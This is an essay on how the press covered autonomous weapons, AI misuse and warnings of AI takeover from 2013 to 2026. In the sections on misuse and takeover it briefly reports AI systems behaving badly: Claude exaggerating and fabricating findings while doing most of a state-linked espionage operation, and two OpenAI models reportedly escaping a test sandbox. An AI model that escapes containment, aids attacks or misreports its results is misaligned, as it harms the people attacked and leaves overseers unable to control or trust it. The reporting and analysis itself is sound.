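The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013 with no victims to show reporters. Human Rights Watch (2013), its first coordinator, described autonomous weapons as "potential future weapons", and Article 36, another member group, told newsrooms in its *Media Advisory* (2013) that armies could deploy them within 20 years. Instead of victims, the organisers presented Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, and a talking robot that issued commands to passers-by in Parliament Square. The news conference drew a strong turn-out, according to the campaign's *Campaign launch in London*, and IBTimes UK's *Global Campaign To Stop Killer Robots Launched In London* mentioned the robot within its first three paragraphs.

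British papers had picked up the story before the launch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which co-founded the campaign, noted a report in the Observer, follow-ups in the Independent and Wired, and items in the Sun, the Daily Star and the Daily Mail. Mines Action Canada, another member, listed early coverage that continued into June, partly because a UN investigator's call for a moratorium in May gave reporters another reason to write about the issue. People who were pleased with the coverage compiled these lists, which don't show how many newspapers ignored the subject.

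The next peak came on 28 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and predicted that they would be feasible within years. According to a summary in a paper from VCDNP (2018), a disarmament centre in Vienna, the letter also said that most AI researchers had no interest in building such weapons and did not want others to tarnish their field by building them. The letter was evidence of what many specialists thought, but it did not report that anyone had built or used a new weapon.

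Much of the coverage focused on two signatories who were not AI researchers, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Even the abstract of *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, an academic article by the political scientist Horowitz (2016), introduces the letter by naming them. The January after the letter, the World Economic Forum held an hour-long televised discussion of the subject at its annual meeting. The share of AI coverage using the "killer robots" frame, as counted by Imbrie and colleagues, also peaked in 2015.

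### Slaughterbots and the campaign's press logs

In November 2017, the same institute released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of nearly eight minutes. It opens with an executive at a product launch showing off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells viewers that the technologies needed already exist. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and develop no effective defence against them.

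Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November, the day government experts opened UN talks on autonomous weapons. The best guide to how much coverage followed is the campaign's own press log. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2018), reports at least 369 articles about that month's UN meetings: 161 in English, 58 in Spanish, 55 in German and the rest in eight other languages.

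That is a lot of coverage for a technical meeting in Geneva, but the total is a rough measure. An intern at Human Rights Watch collected the articles, and the log leaves out some radio and television. It also includes opinion pieces by campaigners and the same Agence France-Presse story from several outlets. Wareham calls the film central to the coverage, but it probably added to a burst that had already begun. The log has a dozen English-language items from 6 and 7 November, before the film came out, which followed open letters from AI researchers to the prime ministers of Australia and Canada.

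A similar log for the following spring, from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), shows how closely coverage followed the schedule of talks. Its English section lists eight items for the three weeks from 13 March to 2 April, and twelve for 9 April alone, the day the next round opened. On 10 April the Daily Mail warned that killer robots could be on battlefields "within a YEAR". In the week before the talks, AI researchers had announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a new laboratory that it ran with an arms company. The Times, CNN, the BBC and Newsweek all reported the boycott on 5 April. The university promised not to develop autonomous weapons, and by 9 April the researchers had called the boycott off. The dispute suited news coverage because it had a named opponent, a threat and a quick ending.

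The campaign compiled these logs around UN meetings, so they were bound to include more articles from those times. Still, the campaigners evidently thought they had to create occasions for coverage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) describes members posing in white boiler suits outside the UN in Geneva in August, and again in New York in October, with red bandanas. The New York Times featured the New York group. The next spring, a robot mascot called David Wreckham performed at the Brandenburg Gate, and Reuters and Politico covered it.

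By November 2019 the highlights were more modest. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) picks out an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and a 20-minute feature that it attributes to CNN but that came from a CNN-branded business channel in Switzerland. The report also reprints a column from City AM, a London business newspaper, saying that AI was everywhere in the news but that few people were discussing automated weapons.

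Diplomats' interest was steadier than the press's. In 2013, 16 states raised the subject in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The number rose every year to 36 in 2016, and was 34 in 2017, by Wareham's count. The campaign also grew, from about 30 organisations at its launch to 301 by the end of 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its accounts show that the campaign spent more on media and communications than on anything else, including staff. Yet the report names only a handful of press appearances that year, among them a quotation in the New York Times and an opinion piece in a Norwegian business daily. Because the report is a summary, not a full log, the contrast with 369 articles in November 2017 is only suggestive. The organisation has outlived its biggest bursts of publicity, as Downs expected of bodies founded during a period of alarm.

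### Whether the phrase itself frightens people

From the start, critics accused the campaign of frightening the public with its name. Gregory McNeal, a columnist at Forbes, called the approach "scare tactics". The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim with a survey of 1,000 Americans, which the polling company YouGov ran from 10 to 12 May 2013, less than three weeks after the launch.

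Survey respondents first read that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop. Half gave their view of "completely autonomous robotic weapons", and the other half gave their view of "completely autonomous lethal robots". Respondents then said whether they supported a campaign for a global treaty, which was described to one half as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and named to the other half as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

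In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) found that 55% of respondents opposed the weapons, including the 39% of respondents who opposed them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. The campaign was supported by 53%. Question wording barely affected either answer. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter concluded that the campaign was channelling popular concern rather than creating it.

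The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the full sample, and it is twice that, or about 7 points, for the difference between two halves of the sample. "Lethal robots" could have raised opposition from 52% to 58% without the survey reliably detecting it. The words "killer robots" appeared only in the question about the campaign, so the survey did not directly test whether they raise opposition to the weapons. Respondents had also just read a description of machines that decide for themselves whom to shoot, which may have alarmed them enough that the name made little difference.

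People's own explanations support that last possibility. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*, Carpenter reports that opponents most often doubted that a machine could judge a situation as well as a human could. Others brought up "the terminator in real life" or called the idea a nightmare. Active-duty troops were the most opposed. Supporters mostly hoped the weapons would protect American soldiers.

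Horowitz later repeated a version of the question with added context and found that opposition depended on the circumstances people had in mind. Carpenter disputed his interpretation in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz pointed out in his reply (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that someone who dislikes all weapons will object to autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy. Headlines also tend to leave out the circumstances because they rarely have room for them.

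If the phrase has an effect, it seems to be on editors. Carpenter thought that it did influence media coverage, and said that campaigners had described it as a way of engaging the media. Good Authority, another political science site, also describes how the media took up the killer robot theme. Public opposition hardly changed. Ipsos polls for the campaign found 61% opposed across 26 countries in December 2018 and 62% across 28 countries two years later. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) announced the second result. People can oppose something when a pollster asks without thinking it important, and none of these surveys measured whether people ranked autonomous weapons among their country's main problems, which is what agenda-setting research looks at.

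### Landmines, lasers and robots

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, compared the campaign with earlier efforts against landmines and blinding lasers, both of which led to treaties. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so he criticizes the campaign as a sympathetic insider. They asked how to win a ban, but much of what they found also helps explain the news coverage.

Campaigners against landmines had statistics from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and the support of Princess Diana. Anyone could recognise a mine and understand what it did. Blinding lasers are a closer parallel to autonomous weapons, because governments banned them in 1995, before armies had widely used them. There were few victims to photograph, but the injury was specific and everybody could imagine going blind.

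Autonomous weapons cause the same injuries as other weapons, and a drone may look the same whether a pilot or a program chooses its targets. Armies can also add autonomy to almost any weapon and switch it on for part of a mission, so it is hard to say which weapons count as autonomous. Rosert and Sauer think the name "killer robots" partly makes up for these problems, and note that news items routinely come with a picture of the Terminator. But the name also makes the danger look like science fiction, which helps governments that want to call a treaty premature.

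Reporters at the scene of an attack usually can't tell whether a person or a weapon's software selected the target, which is the most important fact about the attack. They can photograph the wreckage and the dead, but they can only learn what selected the target from the software, its settings and the army's records. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, by contrast, doctors could tell what had killed people even though Soviet officials covered up the leak.

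Disagreement over the definition of autonomous weapons also makes them harder to cover. In October 2017 the British government told the UN that lethal autonomous weapons "do not and may never exist". Yet Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, already met the usual definition because it selects and attacks a target without human help after launch. An editor could therefore find a credible source for reporting either that such weapons did not exist or that armies already had them.

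### The drones in Libya and Ukraine

The first widely reported claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people came from a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel's March 2021 report, which is more than 500 pages long, described fighting near Tripoli the previous year. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons used against retreating forces. It called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon and said it was programmed to strike without a data link to its operator.

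The report established that the drones were in Libya, and the panel believed they could attack on their own. But the report did not show that any particular drone had done so, and it attributed no death to a machine acting alone. It described the retreating forces as "remotely engaged", which suggests that a person was operating the drones. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack a target unless somebody pressed a button, although the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

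Few journalists noticed these lines for more than two months. In late May the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote about them for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. Other outlets were less cautious, including the New York Post, which ran the headline "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to". This was close to an availability cascade, since outlets stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it, without any new evidence from Libya.

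The Libya report had a place, a named weapon and possible victims, all of which the campaign's earlier publicity had lacked. But nobody produced a video, a survivor or a flight log, and the fighting was already more than a year old, so the story could only develop into an argument over what a few sentences in the report meant.

Reporters have had far more to see in Ukraine, where both sides use drones every day and jam each other's radio signals. Jamming gives engineers a strong reason to add autonomy, because a drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres doesn't need a radio link for that stretch. In July 2024 the New York Times ran an article headlined "A.I. Begins Ushering In an Age of Killer Robots". Much of the technology it described could follow a target after a person had picked it. That is an important military development, but a person still chooses the target,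 which is the decision campaigners most want people to keep. A drone that can follow a chosen vehicle may need only a software update to choose one itself, so reporters have some reason to treat the two abilities as nearly the same, though readers still need to know which one a drone has used.

Autonomous weapons may also appear in thousands of articles that are mainly about a war. An article about a new interceptor drone near Kharkiv, for example, may never use the term "autonomous weapon". A keyword count could therefore show little coverage of autonomy in a year when reporters were describing it from the front line.

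### Minab and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Military AI became a much larger story in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

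The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it until thousands of technology workers protested, and in its 2018 report the campaign celebrates Google's decision to leave. The later system combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence, suggests possible targets and helps officers match them with weapons. Maven is not in itself an autonomous weapon, because people approve the attack and separate weapons carry it out.

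Human approval can still mean very little. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, which may or may not be enough to check the date of a satellite image. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war, so the time per target could have been much longer. These details matter more for understanding what happened at Minab than whether Maven counts as autonomous. Outdated information can also lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used old maps.

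In another story, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

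The two stories overlapped because Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Most of this coverage seems to have been more about a war, a company and a president than about autonomy. Children's deaths, a famous politician and a lawsuit would each make news without any AI. In the Anthropic case, autonomous weapons were one of two uses the company wanted to rule out, and the court arguments that followed were about security and free speech. Reporters had a long dispute between powerful institutions to follow, which the campaign had never given them. The dispute did bring the question of who controls military AI to far more readers than a meeting in Geneva would.

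This judgement is based on what the main stories were about, not on a count of articles. In a useful count, coders would separate articles that explain who or what selected a target from those that mention autonomous weapons only when describing a clause in Anthropic's terms.

### What killer robots may leave out

Some scholars think stories about killer robots have misled the public about what autonomous weapons can do. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that weapons completely beyond human control are still largely conceptual, and that people use their imagination to fill the gaps left by vague definitions. By contrast, *Killer robots*, a CIVICUS Lens article from an alliance of civil society groups, states that autonomous weapons are already "making life-or-death decisions in conflicts without human intervention".

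Part of this disagreement is about words. The Harpy selects which radar to hit, but people decide when and where to launch it, so it is autonomous by the usual definition without being beyond human control. A reader who sees "killer robot" in a headline will probably picture something closer to the Terminator, and to that extent the critics are right that the phrase exaggerates.

They can also argue that coverage of robots crowds out duller questions. After a strike like the one at Minab, somebody needs to ask how old the intelligence was, who checked it, how long they had and whether anyone's doubts reached the officer in charge. An article about whether the machine "decided" to kill may never cover these questions, and it gives the people who approved the target an excuse.

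It is uncertain whether such crowding out happens, and the press has covered target selection in detail at least once. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The army denied that the system identified militants and described it as a database for comparing intelligence. News organisations around the world covered the report, although Lavender did not fire weapons itself. The story had insiders willing to talk and a number that anyone could understand.

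In 2025 the Stop Killer Robots campaign also widened its work to cover AI that helps people choose targets, and in a 2026 statement it objected to any military tool that "reduces a person to a data point for killing". The campaign's well-known name may help get these subjects into the news, but it describes Lavender and Maven badly, since in both cases the army says a person made the decision.

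## AI misuse in the news

News outlets often cover AI misuse, which Allaham and colleagues found in nearly a third of articles about AI's harms. But the forms that could kill the most people have not had the steadiest coverage. There appears to be no count that compares kinds of misuse over several years, but how far particular stories spread, and who supplied them, gives a rough picture.

### Deepfakes

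On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. The voice was a deepfake, a fake recording or image made with AI. The next day, NBC News reported the calls and the state's attorney general announced an investigation. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal.

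The calls had no visible effect on the result, since Biden won easily without being on the ballot. But reporters had a president, an election, a recording they could play and an unknown culprit. In February a New Orleans magician told NBC News he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals. Kramer then admitted arranging the calls, supposedly to warn people about AI, and boasted that $500 had bought "about $5 million worth of action" in press coverage and regulation.

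Three days after the robocalls, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift began to spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. By the end of the week the White House press secretary had called the images alarming. X blocked searches for Swift's name over the weekend, and senators introduced a bill on such images the following Tuesday. Congress eventually passed a different one, the Take It Down Act.

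News organisations could not publish the images, but they had plenty of other pictures of Swift. Such abuse was already happening in 2019, when the Dutch company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic and nearly all of those showing women. Victims who weren't famous sometimes made the news. In September 2023 outlets in many countries reported that boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo had passed around fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls. Police investigated that case, and some of the mothers spoke publicly. National newsrooms had much less to report when a woman found a single fake video of herself.

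Reporters didn't need an AI company's help with any of these stories because they could listen to the recording, see the posts and talk to the victims or their families. They can rarely do this with the more destructive kinds of misuse.

### Cyberattacks

A company that suffers a cyberattack often keeps quiet about it, and its engineers may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI. The AI company is better placed to know, because it can read what customers ask its models to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a group working for the Chinese state and estimated that its Claude model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

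The story spread quickly. The Wall Street Journal had its own early reporting, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Fortune (2025) covered the story the next day, attributing the main claims to Anthropic. Within four days, the Express Tribune, a general newspaper in Pakistan, had published *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025). The link to China and the word "first" probably account for much of this interest, since foreign editors run stories about Chinese spying whether or not they involve AI. But Anthropic did not name the targets, so reporters had no victims to interview and little to follow up.

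On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would release to a group of business partners but not to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody had used it in an attack. Readers didn't need to know how software flaws work to understand that a company had built a product and declined to sell it to most of its customers. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign" and brought the story to people who may never read technology news. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport quoted the announcement and Friedman's alarm, and doubted both.

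The largest of the three cyber stories began on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used on about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that an attacker could use to take over a server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported that officials from the United States to Japan were telling organisations to install the fixes or consider taking their sites down. Many did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could install the fixes safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). An Associated Press explainer published by ABC News, *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026), listed disruption to government services in Britain, Finland and Japan.

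Readers could see this story for themselves by trying to open a website. A local television station in San Diego ran *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) on its website. Some of the language was dramatic. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) described a cyber emergency, and The Week's *PHP* (2026) quoted the BBC's Zoe Kleinman comparing the flaws to an unexploded bomb.

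The known damage was much smaller than the disruption. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts in the first day or so, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. According to The Week, Kleinman hadn't heard of any incidents either, but thought the full extent of the damage might not be clear for a while. The lack of reported damage doesn't show that the warnings were excessive, because they may have helped to prevent break-ins.

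Researchers used AI to find the dangerous PHP flaws and get them fixed, which was not misuse. The fear was that criminals would use AI to attack sites before their owners installed the fix. In the 2025 espionage campaign, attackers did use AI to break into organisations. The PHP story still seems to have spread further because it interrupted people's day and came with instructions from their governments.

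PHP's developers had also known about the flaws since at least 2024, ABC News reported. They had not fixed them, partly because nobody saw a practical way to exploit them. A newspaper that ignored the flaws in 2024 would have been following the best expert opinion available. AI made the flaws dangerous by helping researchers work out the long series of steps an attack required. News coverage followed as soon as the evidence changed.

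### Biological weapons

The general press covered fears of AI-assisted biological weapons when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic gave the model stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because the new one might help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision in a TIME exclusive, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo). He said that in company trials graded by biosecurity experts, novices planning such a weapon did significantly better with the model than with Google or earlier models. Kaplan said of the danger that "we can't rule it out", but did not claim that the model was definitely dangerous.

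OpenAI followed in June, when its executives told Axios that they expected the company's coming models to reach the "high" risk level in its safety rules, meaning the models could give real help to people with little expertise (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In July, OpenAI applied that level to a product for the first time when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out long tasks for a user. It had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, but added the safeguards anyway.

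These decisions got coverage, though much of it was in the business and technology press. NBC News Clone's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures* is a copy of an NBC News story about Anthropic's safeguards. Fortune (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) based their articles about OpenAI's warning on the Axios interview. The technology site eWeek also covered the warning, in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025), and Axios (2025) made the warning the top item in a newsletter for people who follow AI. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), a short item in a general newsletter, covered the ChatGPT Agent decision. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, was about the same decision.

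The media responded modestly when two leading AI companies warned that their products might help an amateur kill a very large number of people. This is easy to understand, because there was no attacker, no victim and no disagreement between the companies, and the claim was conditional. An editor who heard "we can't rule it out" from a company launching a product could reasonably have covered the story for a day and then dropped it.

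Coverage was much broader in September 2026, when Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December and August. In five cases, scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. ABC News ran the Associated Press story as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). On the same day, CBS News published *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) and Salon published *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026). The New York Times ran its article in the politics section, judging by the link in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

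Reporters could now write about the actions of specific people, some of them apparently connected to foreign governments. They also had a timely reason to write. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) noted that warnings that week about AI destroying humanity were drawing attention to biology as well. Interest had started to grow earlier, so these warnings probably added to the coverage but did not start it. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) appeared on the health pages of Axios in August, and *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) relayed a Financial Times article about the danger on 3 September.

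The biology cases also got more coverage than the rest of Anthropic's report, which dealt with cyberattacks and surveillance too. The entry for Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, links to the September report and lists 37 codes of the kind Anthropic gives to the groups it tracks, but the headlines were about five cases of possible weapons research. Reporters choosing what to cover from a single document therefore do not avoid the most destructive kind of misuse, but in 2025 they had no such incident to report.

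Some headlines overstated the evidence. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists had legitimate aims, and most outlets used words such as "possible" or "could have". The technology site HotHardware used no such qualifier in its headline, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). The omission changes the meaning of the story because much research on dangerous viruses has both peaceful and military uses, as the argument over the H5N1 experiments showed.

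### Companies as sources

Nearly everything the public knows about AI-assisted biological risk in these cases came from the companies that sell the models, as did the account of the espionage campaign. The companies also influence how the news comes out. Kaplan spoke to TIME before Claude Opus 4 went on sale, and the magazine briefly published its story too early, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. When OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, it gave the report first to Axios, which covered it in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Bloomberg's brief on the same day, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), was a list of the company's own points.

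One reading of this dependence is that the companies are telling the public about dangers nobody else can see. If so, their reports should include facts that embarrass them, and outsiders should be able to confirm the main claims when they get the chance. Another reading is that the companies are advertising, because a model that could help build a weapon or break into any computer must also be very good at ordinary work. In that case, the claims should mostly make the product look good, come out when that helps sales, and leave outsiders little to check.

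The espionage report has some features of each. Anthropic admitted that Chinese spies used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, neither of which is flattering. But the company did not publish the technical traces that other security teams would need to look for the same attackers, so the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work rests on Anthropic's word. The company also came close to a sales pitch when it argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers made it essential for defence.

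Suspicion that safety warnings were publicity was strongest over Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld from the public. In April 2026 the Guardian published an analysis headlined "'Too powerful for the public': inside Anthropic's bid to win the AI publicity war". According to a summary by Claw Times, the article set the decision beside a run of favourable publicity that included a 10,000-word New Yorker profile, two Wall Street Journal features and a TIME cover, but did not call the safety concerns insincere. Withholding a product costs money, which counts against the idea that the decision was only a stunt. But Anthropic did supply the model to businesses, and the decision brought it a New York Times column, which few advertisements would have done.

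Doubts that AI could find serious flaws in software everyone uses became much harder to defend after October. OpenAI promoted its model's part in the PHP discovery, as Sabin noted, and had an obvious interest in doing so, but PHP's code is public, so others could check. The security company Wiz independently found the flaws with AI, and the PHP Foundation confirmed them and admitted that its own delay was a "structural failure". The US National Security Agency treated the flaws as urgent in a warning that Jacobson (2026) describes in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*. OpenAI's publicity was accurate, but that doesn't prove everything Anthropic said about Mythos, a different model from a different company. Still, anyone who had dismissed such announcements as hype in April would have been badly prepared for October.

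The biological claims are the hardest to test. Outsiders can put questions to the public version of Claude, but its safeguards are meant to block the relevant answers, and Anthropic ran its trials without those safeguards. The company had a commercial reason to avoid the safeguards as well as to advertise them, since blocking too many questions from ordinary biologists could drive customers to a rival. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told TIME. A company that only wanted to seem powerful could also have chosen a less frightening example.

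The September 2026 report looks even more like disclosure than advertising. Anthropic admitted that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access restrictions, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. An advertiser would have had reason to leave out both statements. But Anthropic's proposed remedies included checking users' identities and keeping records of what they do. Companies that run their models on their own servers can do this, while those that let anyone download a model mostly cannot, so the advice also favoured Anthropic's way of doing business.

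On the whole, the disclosure reading explains why these reports exist and why their main claims have held up where outsiders could check them, while the advertising reading explains the exclusives, the timing and some of the emphasis. Reporters can accept that an incident took place without adopting the company's account of its importance, and some did. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, a physician's newsletter, asked whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme at all, and stressed that the company had acted voluntarily because no law required it to. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in its Japanese edition, pointed out that many scientists think existing precautions are enough.

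Public bodies are another source, though so far a less productive one. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). MI5 has no AI model to sell, but a general warning from a spy chief gives reporters fewer facts to work with than five described cases, and the evidence behind such warnings is usually secret.

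News coverage of AI misuse also depends on what companies look for, detect and choose to publish. In September, Anthropic pointed out that no other company had publicly shared evidence of possible weapons research on its platform (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). Other companies may have had no such cases, missed them or chosen not to publish them, and reporters have no way to tell which. The company that publishes the most appears in the most headlines about misuse, which gives its competitors a reason to publish less.

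## Warnings of AI takeover in the news

News about AI misuse describes things people have done, but an AI takeover has not happened, so news about it consists almost entirely of warnings. Well-known figures in science and AI issued several warnings between 2014 and the summer of 2026, and the press usually stopped covering them within days or weeks. In September 2026 a little-known researcher issued another, and within a week it was leading evening news programmes in the United States.

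### From Hawking to the extinction statement

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that AI much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers had not intended and could no longer correct. Many newspaper readers first heard the idea from the physicist Stephen Hawking. That December a BBC reporter asked him about new software that helped him communicate, and he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking was not an AI researcher and had no new finding to report. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), complains that people received such prophecies with "guru-like gravitas".

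Warnings of AI takeover got more coverage in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton's research underlies most modern AI and later won him a Nobel Prize. He told the newspaper that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer thought so. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June the cover of TIME magazine read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted.

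Articles about the dangers of AI can attract readers. A Guardian journalist wrote that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on the best cases, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by a critic of this coverage. An investor's essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. Each report concerns a single article and comes from the person who wrote that article. Still, the two reports make it hard to argue that editors neglected AI takeover because it drove readers away.

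Attention still faded, although Hinton had not changed his mind and the companies were building more capable systems. Freethink reports that by about 2025 the prevailing view of AI had shifted from threat to opportunity, and that campaigners were talking less about extinction and more about national security.

### Leike, Sharma and the July letter

Three later warnings are comparable to the one of September 2026. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month. He had helped to briefly remove the chief executive, Sam Altman,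 the previous November, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the departures as a quarrel within the company.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that the letter got about 1 million views in its first 48 hours. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million, probably from a later count. If so, Sharma's letter eventually got about as many views as Leike's post, and the usual figure of 1 million exaggerates the contrast with September.

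Sharma's letter was also hard to summarize in a headline. He wrote of a series of connected crises, and his concerns ranged from bioterrorism to chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* called the warning "cryptic". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) was a short item in a daily newsletter.

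The third warning, an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, had far more support. Employees of the leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shortly before the letter was published, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software.

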